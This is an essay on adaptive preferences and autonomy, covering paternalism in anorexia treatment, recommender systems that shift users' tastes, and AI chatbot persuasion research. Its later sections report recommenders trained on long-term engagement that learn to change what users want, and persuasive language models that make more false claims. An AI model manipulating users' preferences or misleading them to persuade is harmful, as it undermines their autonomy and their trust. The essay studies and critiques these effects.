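Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, discusses an example from Serene Khader. A woman in a very patriarchal society eats too little to stay healthy so that her husband and children can have more, although there is enough food for everyone. She values this sacrifice and will defend it. According to Enoch (*False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, 2020), her preference is not autonomous even if she endorses it, because a social order that violates her rights shaped it. Her choices then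 lack some of the usual protection against interference.

Pettigrew doubts that preferences produced by injustice always make a person less autonomous. He imagines a gay man in a severely homophobic society who prides himself on never needing help. Since he can't stop the attacks and police intimidation alone, he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time he comes to prefer working with them, and would now choose to do so even if he could succeed on his own. Oppression produced this preference, but it would be odd to say that the preference makes him less autonomous.

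Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's criterion is circular. In an imaginary society, women learn to care mainly for others and men learn to pursue their own interests, both within reasonable limits, and everyone gets the role they have learned to want. Whether this society is oppressive depends partly on whether those preferences are adaptive in the bad way, but according to Enoch, that depends on whether the society is oppressive.

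Even if Enoch is right about the woman who starves herself, her preference may still be a guide to what is good for her. Her society heavily punishes women who don't make such sacrifices, so an aid worker who made her eat a full share might expose her to her husband's anger and her neighbours' contempt. If she had weighed these consequences and chosen to eat less, Pettigrew would not call her preference adaptive, because she would only be choosing the better of two bad options. But even if she has never thought about the consequences, her preference may protect her from them. Khader would have outsiders talk to such women about what they get in return for their sacrifices before trying to change anything.

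A preference can also become a better guide to a person's good with time. Suppose a girl grows up where only boys go to school, and comes to prefer weaving to reading. At fifty she is the best weaver in the district. A teacher offers her a place in a class, and she says she would rather weave. Her answer is now good evidence of what will make her life go well, because her skill, her income and most of her friendships depend on weaving. The same answer at seven would have been much weaker evidence. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

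*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* separates the claim that welfare consists in satisfying preferences from the claim that preferences are only evidence of welfare. If preferences are only evidence, a preference's bad origin matters only when it makes the preference worse evidence of the person's welfare.

We may learn different things from the same preference when circumstances change. Pettigrew mentions a lesbian woman in Britain in 2012 who preferred to stay unmarried because she could not marry the person she loved. The preference spared her some frustration at the time, but two years later it might have kept her from a marriage she would have enjoyed. Changing the law was enough to let her reconsider, so nobody had to override her preference.

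### Does an inauthentic refusal still count?

Soft paternalists argue that a choice based on someone else's values is not voluntary, so preventing it serves the person's own will. This works well for Mill's man on the bridge, who wants to live. It may also work for the hostage, who still loves her mother and dislikes cruelty, because her captor left those values alone. But the argument is weakest when the manipulation has been most thorough. Beth's brainwashers replaced every value that competed with philosophy, so someone who stopped her from working twelve hours a day would be serving values she no longer holds.

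The argument also treats a refusal too much like consent. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), Pettigrew imagines that your family punished you as a child whenever you wanted something for yourself. You now sincerely want others to have whatever they want, so when a guest admires an ornament, you offer it to him. Pettigrew thinks it would be wrong for the guest to take it, though less wrong than if he had threatened you.

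If that is right, a badly formed "yes" may fail to give another person permission. A guest who doubts your "yes" should therefore leave the ornament on the shelf, but his doubt doesn't entitle him to rearrange your house for your own good. Similarly, a surgeon who learns that a patient was manipulated into agreeing to a risky trial should not operate.

A badly formed "no" is different, because a doctor normally needs consent to touch a patient. Even if her refusal has no authority, she hasn't consented. Her doctor is then in roughly the same position as if she were unconscious. He may perhaps act in her interests, but he has to show what those are, and unlike an unconscious patient, she will resist.

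Enoch distinguishes two kinds of autonomy that are easy to confuse. Autonomy as sovereignty is, roughly, having the final say over one's own life, while autonomy as nonalienation is living by one's own deepest commitments. A person whose captor gave her new values may lack nonalienation but still have a claim to sovereignty. Similarly, voters who have believed propaganda may elect a government that does not reflect what they care about, but this does not give a neighbouring country the right to govern them.

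### Saving many years at a small cost to freedom

Some philosophers justify intervention without claiming that the person's values are inauthentic. In *Why Even a Liberal Can Justify Limited Paternalistic Intervention in Anorexia Nervosa*, Hawkins accepts that most adults with anorexia have decision-making capacity and argues that it is still sometimes right to treat them by force.

Hawkins's argument depends on the idea of a prudential mistake, a choice that leaves a person with far less welfare than she would otherwise have had. Hawkins measures welfare by the person's own responses, holding that nothing is good for someone at a given time unless she enjoys it or sees value in it at that time. But a person can be wrong about how she will respond to something she doesn't yet have.

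Mill opposed paternalism partly because people usually judge their own welfare better than others do. Hawkins replies that "usually" leaves room for exceptions. Many people who recovered from anorexia after forced treatment are glad they recovered and think the treatment was justified. Hawkins agrees that their gratitude is not consent, but takes it as evidence of how a similar patient would feel. Anorexia also narrows a person's attention to food and weight, which explains why the patient ignores this evidence. One forced intervention could save many years that she would value, and she would still make nearly all her own decisions.

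This argument is attractive because doctors would have to find out whether people like E are usually glad afterwards, rather than who she really is. Researchers could answer the first question, although the patients they have interviewed so far may not be much like E. Hawkins accepts that doctors will sometimes be wrong, as long as they are right considerably more often.

Tarasenko-Struc objects that a doctor could use the same reasoning on a Jehovah's Witness. The doctor would tell him that he will die without a transfusion and can follow his religion as much as he likes once he leaves the hospital. Hawkins has a partial answer, since a Witness who keeps his faith may regard the transfusion as a violation for the rest of his life. But this depends on how Witnesses happen to feel afterwards. Suppose a doctor had forced red cells on a Witness in August 2026. By October his church was leaving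 red cells to his conscience, and he might well have been glad to be alive. Most people would still say that the doctor had wronged him, even if she had known the rule was about to change.

In other work, Hawkins builds a similar idea into the definition of capacity. On this account, a patient can pass the four-part test and still lack capacity if there is good evidence that she is making a serious prudential mistake and she has a condition known to make such mistakes more likely. Tarasenko-Struc gives the counterexample of a man dependent on nicotine who keeps refusing a nasal spray that would help him stop smoking. Both criteria seem to apply to him, but hardly anyone would say that he lacks the capacity to refuse the spray.

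The same man might later develop early lung cancer and refuse chemotherapy because it failed to save his mother. His prognosis is good, so refusing is a serious mistake. He is still dependent on nicotine, a condition that makes people prone to mistakes, but his dependence has nothing to do with this refusal.

Hawkins could deal with the cancer case by requiring that the condition cause the mistake. The nasal spray case doesn't threaten her argument about forced treatment, because that argument concerns mistakes with terrible and irreversible consequences, and the man can accept the spray next year. But suppose he refuses a single operation that would almost certainly cure him, because his mother's death has left him unable to think calmly about hospitals. If most people who have the operation are glad they did, Hawkins's argument seems to justify operating on him by force. Hawkins says such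 cases are rare, but frightened patients who refuse good treatment are not especially rare.

### Is the duty to respect refusals weaker in anorexia?

Simona Giordano gives respect for autonomy more independent weight than Hawkins does. As Tarasenko-Struc reads her, a competent refusal creates a strong duty that does not depend on the patient's welfare, but other duties can occasionally outweigh it. Giordano thinks this duty is weaker in anorexia because the death is avoidable and the condition reversible, because the patient may live many happy years and be grateful for the treatment, and because her family and friends will suffer greatly if she dies.

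The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *Understanding Eating Disorders* reports a limited exception, which Giordano calls her "brave claim": carers may have to accept a competent patient's refusal of life-saving treatment.

Tarasenko-Struc replies that all three reasons can apply to other patients whom doctors may not treat by force. A Jehovah's Witness's death is even easier to prevent, his family will grieve too, and some people leave the faith. A man on hunger strike over climate change may also have a loving family, and his resolve could weaken. Giordano accepts part of this conclusion. She thinks doctors should transfuse a Witness by force if he would later give up the relevant beliefs and be grateful, but a doctor at the bedside cannot know whether he will.

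Jennifer Radden argues that other people partly make up who a patient is, so the patient may not be the only one entitled to decide whether she is fed. This view could give the patient's family a say. But Tarasenko-Struc points out that it could also let a conservative family overrule a Jehovah's Witness who wants a transfusion.

### Should her will settle the matter?

The deeper objection to Hawkins concerns how a doctor should think about a refusal, and relies on a distinction from Groll. Bob has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube in his stomach. He understands that the operation has small risks and large benefits, but he refuses it. His doctor considers what would be best for him, gives a lot of weight to his wishes, and tells him she has decided against the operation because he opposes it. Bob gets what he wants, but he has good reason to be annoyed, because the decision was his to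 make.

Groll would say that the doctor treated Bob's will as substantially decisive when she should have treated it as structurally decisive. A person's will is substantially decisive if it outweighs everything else in a judgement about what is good for them. It is structurally decisive if it settles the matter, so that the doctor is not entitled to weigh Bob's good at all, though she may still try to persuade him.

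Carl needs the same operation and also refuses it, but he is confused, believes in a conspiracy involving his doctor and has never been competent to decide such things. Somebody else must decide for him, with only his good in mind. His wishes still matter, because forcing the operation on him could do more harm than good, and because having things go as he wants may be part of a good life even for him. His surrogate may therefore decide against the operation simply because Carl does not want it.

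Tarasenko-Struc uses this distinction against Hawkins. When we respect a competent adult's self-destructive decision, we don't first calculate how much freedom is worth to him. If Hawkins's doctor makes that calculation and then lets the patient refuse, she has still treated the decision as hers to make.

It is less clear how a doctor should treat somebody whose values are inauthentic. Groll says that a person's will has authority over her own good if it is "intact", but admits that this needs further explanation. If manipulation leaves Helen's will intact, her refusal to leave settles the matter. Otherwise, she is in Carl's position, and her refusal still counts as part of her good. Since she is happy and capable, and would be miserable outside, it might well outweigh everything else. Pugh warns that if a standard of autonomy is too demanding, people lose authority over decisions that others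 should respect, and if it is too lenient, harmful decisions gain an authority they should not have.

Groll also leaves open why it is wrong to override a competent person who is about to make a bad choice, which he calls a hard question. He later argued that each competent adult has a right to be the only person who acts solely or mainly for that adult's own good, though *On the Normative Connection Between Paternalism and Rights* (2022) disputes that they have this particular right. His distinction explains what a doctor does wrong when she overrules Bob, but it does not prove that this wrong is always worse than losing forty good years. Hawkins denies that a liberal has to think it is.

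### The cure changes her too

Anyone who objects to a value because of how a person acquired it has to apply the same standard to a treatment that changes it. Suppose a court finds out what the dean did to Beth and orders the brainwashers to restore her old values the next night. They would bypass her judgement just as they did the first time. She would wake up approving of the change because she would be judging it by the restored values.

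Most people would probably still want the court to do this, because Beth formed those values herself and the brainwashers would only be restoring what they took. An origin test can support the same conclusion if it is applied to a value's whole history instead of its most recent cause. But suppose the court acts ten years later, when Beth has written books and made friends through philosophy. Reversing the brainwashing would then destroy a life she has built, and the order looks much more like a second assault.

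Doctors often can't restore an anorexia patient's earlier adult values, because many patients fell ill as children. Food, unlike an argument, changes what a patient wants without giving her a reason to want it. Ahlin Marceta considers whether a recovery can be inauthentic. Leon Kass thinks that someone who overcomes a fear by facing it can understand how her effort produced the result, whereas she plays no part in what a drug does to her. Ahlin Marceta is not convinced that anything beyond intuition supports distinguishing authentic from inauthentic recovery.

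One of his examples is Tess, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. Tess, who had survived child abuse and suffered from depression, was astonished by how she felt on Prozac. About eight months after she stopped taking it, she told Kramer, "I'm not myself." She seems to have felt most like herself on the drug. This suggests that a cause that acts directly on the brain can still produce a state that the person recognises as her own.

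But Tess took the drug willingly. If J asks for treatment because he wants to be free of anorexia, his recovery passes Christman's early test, since he approves of the process that changes him. E would resist that process at every step, so the love of life she acquired in hospital would be suspect by the same standard that makes her love of thinness suspect.

Defenders of treatment can reply that food restores a patient's ability to judge without telling her what to conclude. An example from the Blog of the APA supports this. Holt has never wanted children but agrees to have one under pressure from a partner and a society that punishes childless people. Looking after the child changes Holt's outlook, and games that once seemed dull now seem part of the bond between them. Pettigrew thinks that if Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, because the pressure forced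 Holt to pay attention to parenthood but left them free to make up their own mind about it. A family that punishes a child for wanting things leaves the child much less free to do so.

By the same reasoning, a force-fed patient could come to value her life in a way that is her own, if her doctors let her find out what it is like without starvation and then accept her opinion of it. But this only helps to show that the new values can be hers, not that force-feeding her was acceptable. Pettigrew himself calls the pressure on Holt unjust.

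A defender might say instead that the new values become the patient's own as she lives by them. This is plausible, but if so, Helen's devotion must also have become her own after ten years.

### When might force be justified?

People who defend overriding a refusal mostly do so within narrow limits. The harm must be grave, and Hawkins has in mind mistakes that are both terrible and irreversible. It should also be urgent, because while there is time, others can still try to persuade the person. Even E might be willing to stay in hospital because of the physical effects of starvation, and Tarasenko-Struc hopes that she could then come to accept therapy. Helen's health is not in danger, so her sister can keep trying to persuade her by letter.

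The intervention must also be likely to help. Hawkins would not allow force where there is reason to think full recovery is unlikely, and recovery becomes less likely the longer a person has been ill. This rule would count heavily against force-feeding Patricia, who has been ill since she was about ten. Hawkins also thinks force should be a last resort, because it tends to make later therapy less effective and is associated with a higher risk of suicide. The association with suicide is weak evidence that force causes harm, since doctors are more likely to use force on the patients who are most ill.

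Giordano's *Anorexia nervosa. A case for exceptionalism in ethical decision-making* (2019) likewise allows coercion late in the illness only if there is a concrete possibility of recovery and of a much better quality of life. But Giordano adds that early intervention may be easier to justify. This is hard to reconcile with treating coercion as a last resort, because a doctor who tries everything else first may use up the years in which treatment was most likely to work. Another advantage of early intervention is that a patient who has been ill for six months probably still has other values to go back to. But doctors who intervene early will use force on some people who would have recovered without it.

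The case for intervening should depend on whether the intervention is reversible, as well as whether the harm is. Doctors can stop feeding a patient after two weeks, and she can lose the weight again if she still wants to. A change in her values is harder to undo, because she will judge any proposal to undo it by her new values. This is a reason to prefer interventions that leave her realistically able to return to her old way of life.

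It is also a reason to remove the influence before trying to replace the value. If Helen spends two weeks with her sister and then wants to go back, her devotion may still have a bad origin, as Beth's does, but her sister can no longer say that someone is controlling Helen. Going further would mean changing Helen directly, as deprogrammers did.

Finally, someone other than the person intervening should review the decision. A parent who wants her daughter back, or a doctor who has spent months trying to save a patient, is badly placed to judge whether the patient's refusal is really hers. A reviewer who shares their values may repeat their mistakes, so the patient also needs someone to argue for the values she has now. Reviews should recur, because a patient who cannot think clearly now may be able to in a few months. The reviewer also needs the power to stop the treatment, which the Court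 of Protection lacked when Patricia asked it for help.

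## Do recommender systems make preferences inauthentic?

A patient whom doctors force-feed at least knows that other people are trying to change her. The man whose video app drew him from cooking into a political quarrel had no such warning, and nobody at the company had decided that he should change. The app used a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what will hold that user's attention.

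People make two complaints about recommender systems. One is that they serve desires a user already has but wishes he didn't. The other is that they change what he wants, which is called preference shift. A man who watches celebrity gossip until two in the morning and hates himself for it can make the first complaint himself. The second often has to come from someone else, because a man whose interests have changed may be content with the new ones.

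### How a feed ranks posts

In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) describes four stages of recommendation, following an account by Luke Thorburn, Priyanjana Bengani and Jonathan Stray. The platform first removes or flags posts that break its rules. It then narrows millions of items to about 500 that might interest the user, and scores each one. Finally, it adjusts the order, for instance so that one person's posts don't fill the whole screen.

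To score a post, the system estimates how likely the user is to like it, comment on it or share it, mostly from what similar users did with similar posts. It multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results. Brown quotes a simplified formula:

Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × expected viewing time − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

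Suppose the man's app has two clips to rank. One is a bread-making lesson that he would be glad to have watched. The other shows two politicians insulting each other, and he would probably share it in anger and regret it later that day. Neither clip comes from a fake account or counts as low-quality news. The figures below are invented. P stands for probability, and viewing time is in minutes.

| | Weight | Bread lesson: estimate | Points | Insults: estimate | Points |
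|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Comment | 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Share | 10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.00 |
| Viewing time | 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| Clickbait | −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | −1.50 |
| Total | | | 2.76 | | 4.20 |

The insults score much higher than the bread lesson, even after a deduction for possible clickbait. The bread lesson would score only 3.36 even if the man were certain to like it. His regret doesn't affect the scores because the formula has no term for it.

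Real formulas are longer and change often. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported that in the formula Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a like counted half as much as a retweet. X, as Twitter is now called, released new code for its main feed in January 2026. According to PPC Land, the code predicts actions such as replying, sharing and following the author, and subtracts points if the user seems likely to block, mute or report the author or to press "not interested". So X's formula allows for some regret. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that users of the 2023 version could improve their feeds by spending a little time on negative feedback. But if a man shares a clip, argues about it for an hour and then feels ashamed, he has given the system mostly positive signals.

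### Desires the user disowns

Brown thinks authenticity has at least two dimensions. A person acts on desires she endorses on reflection, which is Frankfurt's criterion, and she understands herself. Brown argues that current feeds damage the first by design, because they rely on users' behaviour, which is a poor guide to what people want to want.

Suppose a user watches a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, hated it and kept watching, or looked away from the screen because his wife was talking to him. The system records twelve seconds in every case and will probably show him more videos of that kind. In the 1970s, the economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that we can't learn what people prefer just by observing what they choose, and that we also have to ask them.

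There is good evidence that many people want to use their phones less than they do. Brown cites an experiment in which Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their screen time that they could not easily override. Although nobody paid them to, 78 per cent set limits that constrained their use, and they kept doing so into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks.

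However, setting a limit and deleting an app after every late night are also behaviour, and a company could learn a good deal from them about which desires its users disown. Brown's argument works better as a criticism of the signals that platforms weight most heavily than as a claim that behaviour can't reveal what people endorse.

This complaint also doesn't require anyone to judge whether the user's values are authentic. The man who hates his late nights already disowns the desire that keeps him awake. He resembles J, the swimmer who experienced anorexia as an alien force. A feed that helped him stop would serve his own ends, and if he asked for that help, it wouldn't be paternalism.

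### What people learn from their feeds

Brown also thinks feeds can help people understand themselves. In 2023 the BBC journalist Ellie House said that before she realised she was bisexual, Netflix had recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and Spotify had suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". Brown also imagines Hao, a bisexual man who has been with his wife since his early twenties. Hao notices how much of his feed is meant for LGBTQ+ people and starts to wonder what part his bisexuality should play in his life.

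The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to learning about one's own mind from software that generalises from other people. You shouldn't conclude that you are angry just because a wristband indicates it. Brown agrees but points out that House and Hao treated the recommendations only as a reason to ask themselves a question, which they then answered themselves.

They could still be wrong about why the system showed them what it did. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim, keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she is behaving like a conservative, and limits contact with her conservative relatives to correct this. But the system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London where many Muslims live, rather than because she behaves like a conservative.

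Brown therefore wants platforms to let users control their feeds and to explain what they recommend. A platform could ask people what they want to see, let them use a ranking service run by somebody else, or let them tell a chatbot to change the feed. It would also have to explain what it means by "similar". Telling Farah that users like her watched these posts explains nothing unless she also learns whether those users behave like her or share her postcode. Such explanations are hard to provide because the most complex models find patterns that even their designers can't easily describe.

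Another difficulty is that most users ignore the controls they already have. Brown replies that the evidence for this concerns buttons such as "see fewer posts like this", and that people might use better tools. *Tasteply* (2026) presents a prototype of one such tool, which displays a user's lasting and passing preferences as objects in a space and lets her change her feed by moving among them. Its five test users could steer their feeds this way, but the trial is too small to show whether millions of people would use such a tool.

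Control could also get in the way of self-understanding. If Spotify had played only what House asked for, she would probably never have seen the playlist that made her think. Brown suggests that a platform could tell users what it has detected and ask whether they want more of it. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) uses a mathematical model to give a more general reason to preserve some variety. In the model, a consumer discovers her preferences by trying things, but she can fail to do so if the things she tries always vary together. For example, a woman whose app shows her only Scandinavian crime dramas can't find out whether she likes the crime or the Scandinavian setting.

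None of these remedies would do much about the second complaint. If the man who wanted to learn to cook now cares more about the quarrel, he will use his new controls to ask for more of it.

### Why it can pay to change the user

A recommender trained only to get the next click has no incentive to change users' tastes, though it may change them by accident. But since the late 2010s, companies including YouTube and Meta have also trained recommenders to increase engagement over longer periods, often with reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts towards those that bring more total reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) explains why this creates an incentive to change people's preferences. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because more content exists for them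 or because people who hold them strongly watch more. If the system moves a user towards such a preference, it gets more engagement from that user later.

Suppose the man watches three minutes of cooking clips on each visit. If he were shown political clips instead, he would watch for only one minute per visit at first, but after ten visits he would be hooked and watch for eight. Over the first ten visits, he would watch 30 minutes of cooking or 10 of politics. Over a hundred visits, he would watch 300 minutes of cooking or 10 + (90 × 8) = 730 of politics. Training the software to maximise his viewing time over a hundred visits favours politics, even though cooking would do better on the next visit. Nobody has to intend to change what he likes, and the software doesn't need any concept of a preference.

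Carroll and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users who all began with similar tastes. The recommender trained for the long term moved nearly all of them to the same new taste, and the short-term one did this to a lesser degree. The long-term recommender also got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71 on the researchers' scale. But its recommendations had almost no value when judged by the users' original tastes, scoring −0.08 compared with 1.99 for the short-term one.

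The researchers then retrained the long-term system with a penalty for shifting users' preferences too far. Its recommendations scored 6.21 when judged by users' original tastes, while engagement fell to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which would matter to a company that sells advertising.

The simulation shows that the incentive can lead a recommender to change users' preferences, but Carroll and colleagues deliberately designed it so that changing users would benefit the system, and they assumed that people drift towards whichever preferences are convenient. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. The paper also uses "preference" to mean only whatever explains a user's next choice, which is very different from a value.

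### Putting a cap on influence

If some influence is unavoidable, a designer could try to limit it. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a constraint they call bounded influence. It compares the preferences a person would have under the system with those she would have under some baseline, such as a different feed or none. At each time t, the divergence between them is

Δ(t) = distance between (expected preferences at t with the system) and (expected preferences at t under the baseline).

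A system is acceptable only if Δ(t) never exceeds a limit δ and the sum of Δ(t) over all steps stays within a budget B.

Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how much the man cares about politics compared with cooking. We follow him for four months, with δ set to 0.25 and B to 0.60. Without the app, his interest in politics would have risen slightly because of an approaching election. With a simpler version of the app that shows the newest clips first, it would have risen much more.

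| Month | With the ranked feed | Without the app | Divergence | With newest clips first | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Total | | | 0.70 | | 0.22 |

The ranked feed breaks both limits in the fourth month when compared with life without the app, but stays well within them when compared with the simpler app. The man, the feed and the interest he ends up with are the same in both comparisons.

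Kanwal and Tran say that the cap on each step limits the speed of change, but in their formula it limits the size of the gap, so the whole 0.25 could appear in the first month. The cap on the total counts a lasting gap again every month, so a shift of 0.05 that never grew would exceed the budget in the thirteenth month, even if the man was happy with it.

The bigger difficulty is choosing the baseline, which raises the same problem as asking whether a person would hold a value if the influence had never happened. If a rival app would have drawn the man into the same quarrel, a baseline that includes the rival would show no divergence. We need to know which influences are acceptable before we can decide whether to leave the rival out.

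Carroll and colleagues used a feed of random items as one baseline and called the resulting changes "natural". A random feed does not seem natural, though it does remove the system's power to choose. Kanwal and Tran do not settle on a baseline. They suggest that an educational system might be compared with a human tutor, and they accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction.

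One of their framework's other constraints requires that the user, judging by her final preferences, approve of the whole process. Beth would have approved the morning after her brainwashing, so this constraint does not rule out cases like hers. The cap on influence is needed for that, and it works only with a suitable baseline.

### Do real feeds change people?

Three large field experiments published since late 2025 tested whether changing a feed changes political attitudes. All three used volunteers in the United States.

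Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 users of X to use either the ranked feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, *Nature*, 2026). About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed. Among these, those who switched to the ranked feed moved to the right on several questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were also 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively.

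People who switched the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, did not change their opinions noticeably. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed, and Gauthier and colleagues think this partly explains the lack of change. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched.

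This result is important because it suggests that turning off a feed doesn't remove all of its effects. But no participant switched the ranking on and then off again during the experiment, so the persistence is inferred from two different groups. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

In the second experiment, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, November 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for a week, after a three-day baseline. Some saw fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic norms, and others saw more. On a 0-to-100 scale of how warmly they felt towards the other party, those who saw fewer such posts became about 2.1 degrees warmer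 than their control group, and those who saw more became about 2.5 degrees colder. Nearly three quarters of participants reported no effect on their experience of X. The researchers took their last measurement the day after the experiment, so they don't know how long the change lasted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the longest of the three. For six months around the 2024 presidential election, they tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. Together, the rankings reduced the gap between how people felt about their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on the same kind of scale. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence, and users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey,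 and the researchers did not test whether the effect lasted after people stopped using the new feeds.

These experiments show that feeds can change opinions and feelings, usually by a small amount, but none shows that feeds change values. Someone's opinion of Ukraine's president can change because she has read different claims about him, even if she still cares about the same things. The ranking of political issues comes closer to measuring a value, but a person may also move crime up her list because she now believes there is more of it. Piccardi and colleagues asked participants about their personal values, but only before the experiment. Party identification, probably the most lasting commitment that Gauthier and colleagues measured, didn't change.

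But seven weeks, or even six months, is a short time to change a value. The man with the app took a year, and some people have used such feeds since childhood. An experimenter can't easily assign people to spend ten years with or without a feed. Small average effects could also hide large effects on a few people, as the figures from the Unification Church's workshops could.

The experiments also make it harder to say which influences bypass people's judgement. Some of the posts that users read after switching to X's ranked feed presumably gave reasons. Like the passengers who talked with their hijackers, these users may have used their judgement on evidence that somebody else had selected. Piccardi and colleagues made people warmer towards their opponents, and most of them didn't notice any change. Many readers will approve of that effect, but it was no less hidden than the opposite one.

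### The man and his quarrel

Whether the man's interest in the quarrel passes an origin test depends on the version of the test. It passes if only a manipulator can make a value inauthentic, because nobody set out to give it to him, but it may fail if hidden influence is enough. Colburn would ask whether the interest could survive the man's finding out that it began with the weight on shares. A feed has no aims, like an illness, but it adjusts to him as a captor would. If he began to lose interest in one side of the quarrel, the ranking could soon show him an angrier clip or a new villain. While he uses the app, his interest depends partly on a process that responds to his boredom.

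On an endorsement test, the interest is his own if he is glad to have it, and he may well be. In the more demanding, informed version, he first sees a record of the whole year, including the cooking clips he never saw and the hours he spent on the quarrel. He probably still has most of the standards he had before he installed the app, such as not being rude to strangers and eating with his children. If the quarrel looks bad by those standards, he has his own reason to give it up. But if it looks good, perhaps because he has always hated corruption and the quarrel is about corruption, the feed may have led him to a cause he would have wanted anyway.

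Under a stability test, the man's year of steady interest is some evidence that the interest is authentic, but he had the app the whole time. A better test would be a month without it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their original preferences. It assumes, following some psychological research, that people tend to return to a baseline after a temporary change. In that model, recommendations can eventually stop directly affecting such users. If the man is like them, his interest should fade. But turning off only the ranking might not be enough, because the accounts he followed during the year would still show him posts about the quarrel.

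On an identity test, his interest fits badly with the man who wanted to learn to cook, although wanting to cook was hardly central to his character. It fits much better with his present life if he has joined a party, made friends there and started going to council meetings. If he has only watched clips and argued with strangers, his present life may not contain much that the interest could fit.

Suppose the same app introduced his sister to Georgian choral singing. She had never heard of it either, and the app used the same formula to pick her clips, showing her what people like her kept watching. She now sings in a choir every Thursday and is learning the language. When her brother explains how the ranking works, she is unbothered and keeps singing. Her interest has the same kind of origin as his, so anyone who calls his inauthentic because of its origin must say the same of hers.

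## Does persuasion by AI make values inauthentic?

The man's video app could show him other people's arguments about the quarrel, but it couldn't answer his objections. A chatbot can answer objections, write new arguments for each person who uses it, and carry on for as long as that person likes.

A chatbot may change a person's mind by giving her reasons she finds good, or it may do so some other way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that experts disagree about where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins. If a chatbot working for a political campaign gave her only true reasons but never mentioned the campaign, that would be partly rational persuasion and partly manipulation.

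### How far a conversation moves people

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* and later published in *Science*. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade each participant of a set position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. In an average version of the experiment, participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed about 40 per cent of the original effect.

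Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point of persuasion, although many people had feared that models would persuade by tailoring arguments to each user. Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence worked much better, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 when it was simply told to be persuasive. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

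The models also became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate, while the average was under six, with 16 per cent inaccurate. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make up its facts, it made more false claims but didn't change more minds.

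Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with skilled people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four of them were world champions. The debaters chose the issues themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. They moved people 8.3 points, and the models moved people 4.6 points more. The models lost this advantage when the researchers limited them to a person's message length and writing speed, which cut their checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

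This team also waited longer, five to ten months, before following people up. By then, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

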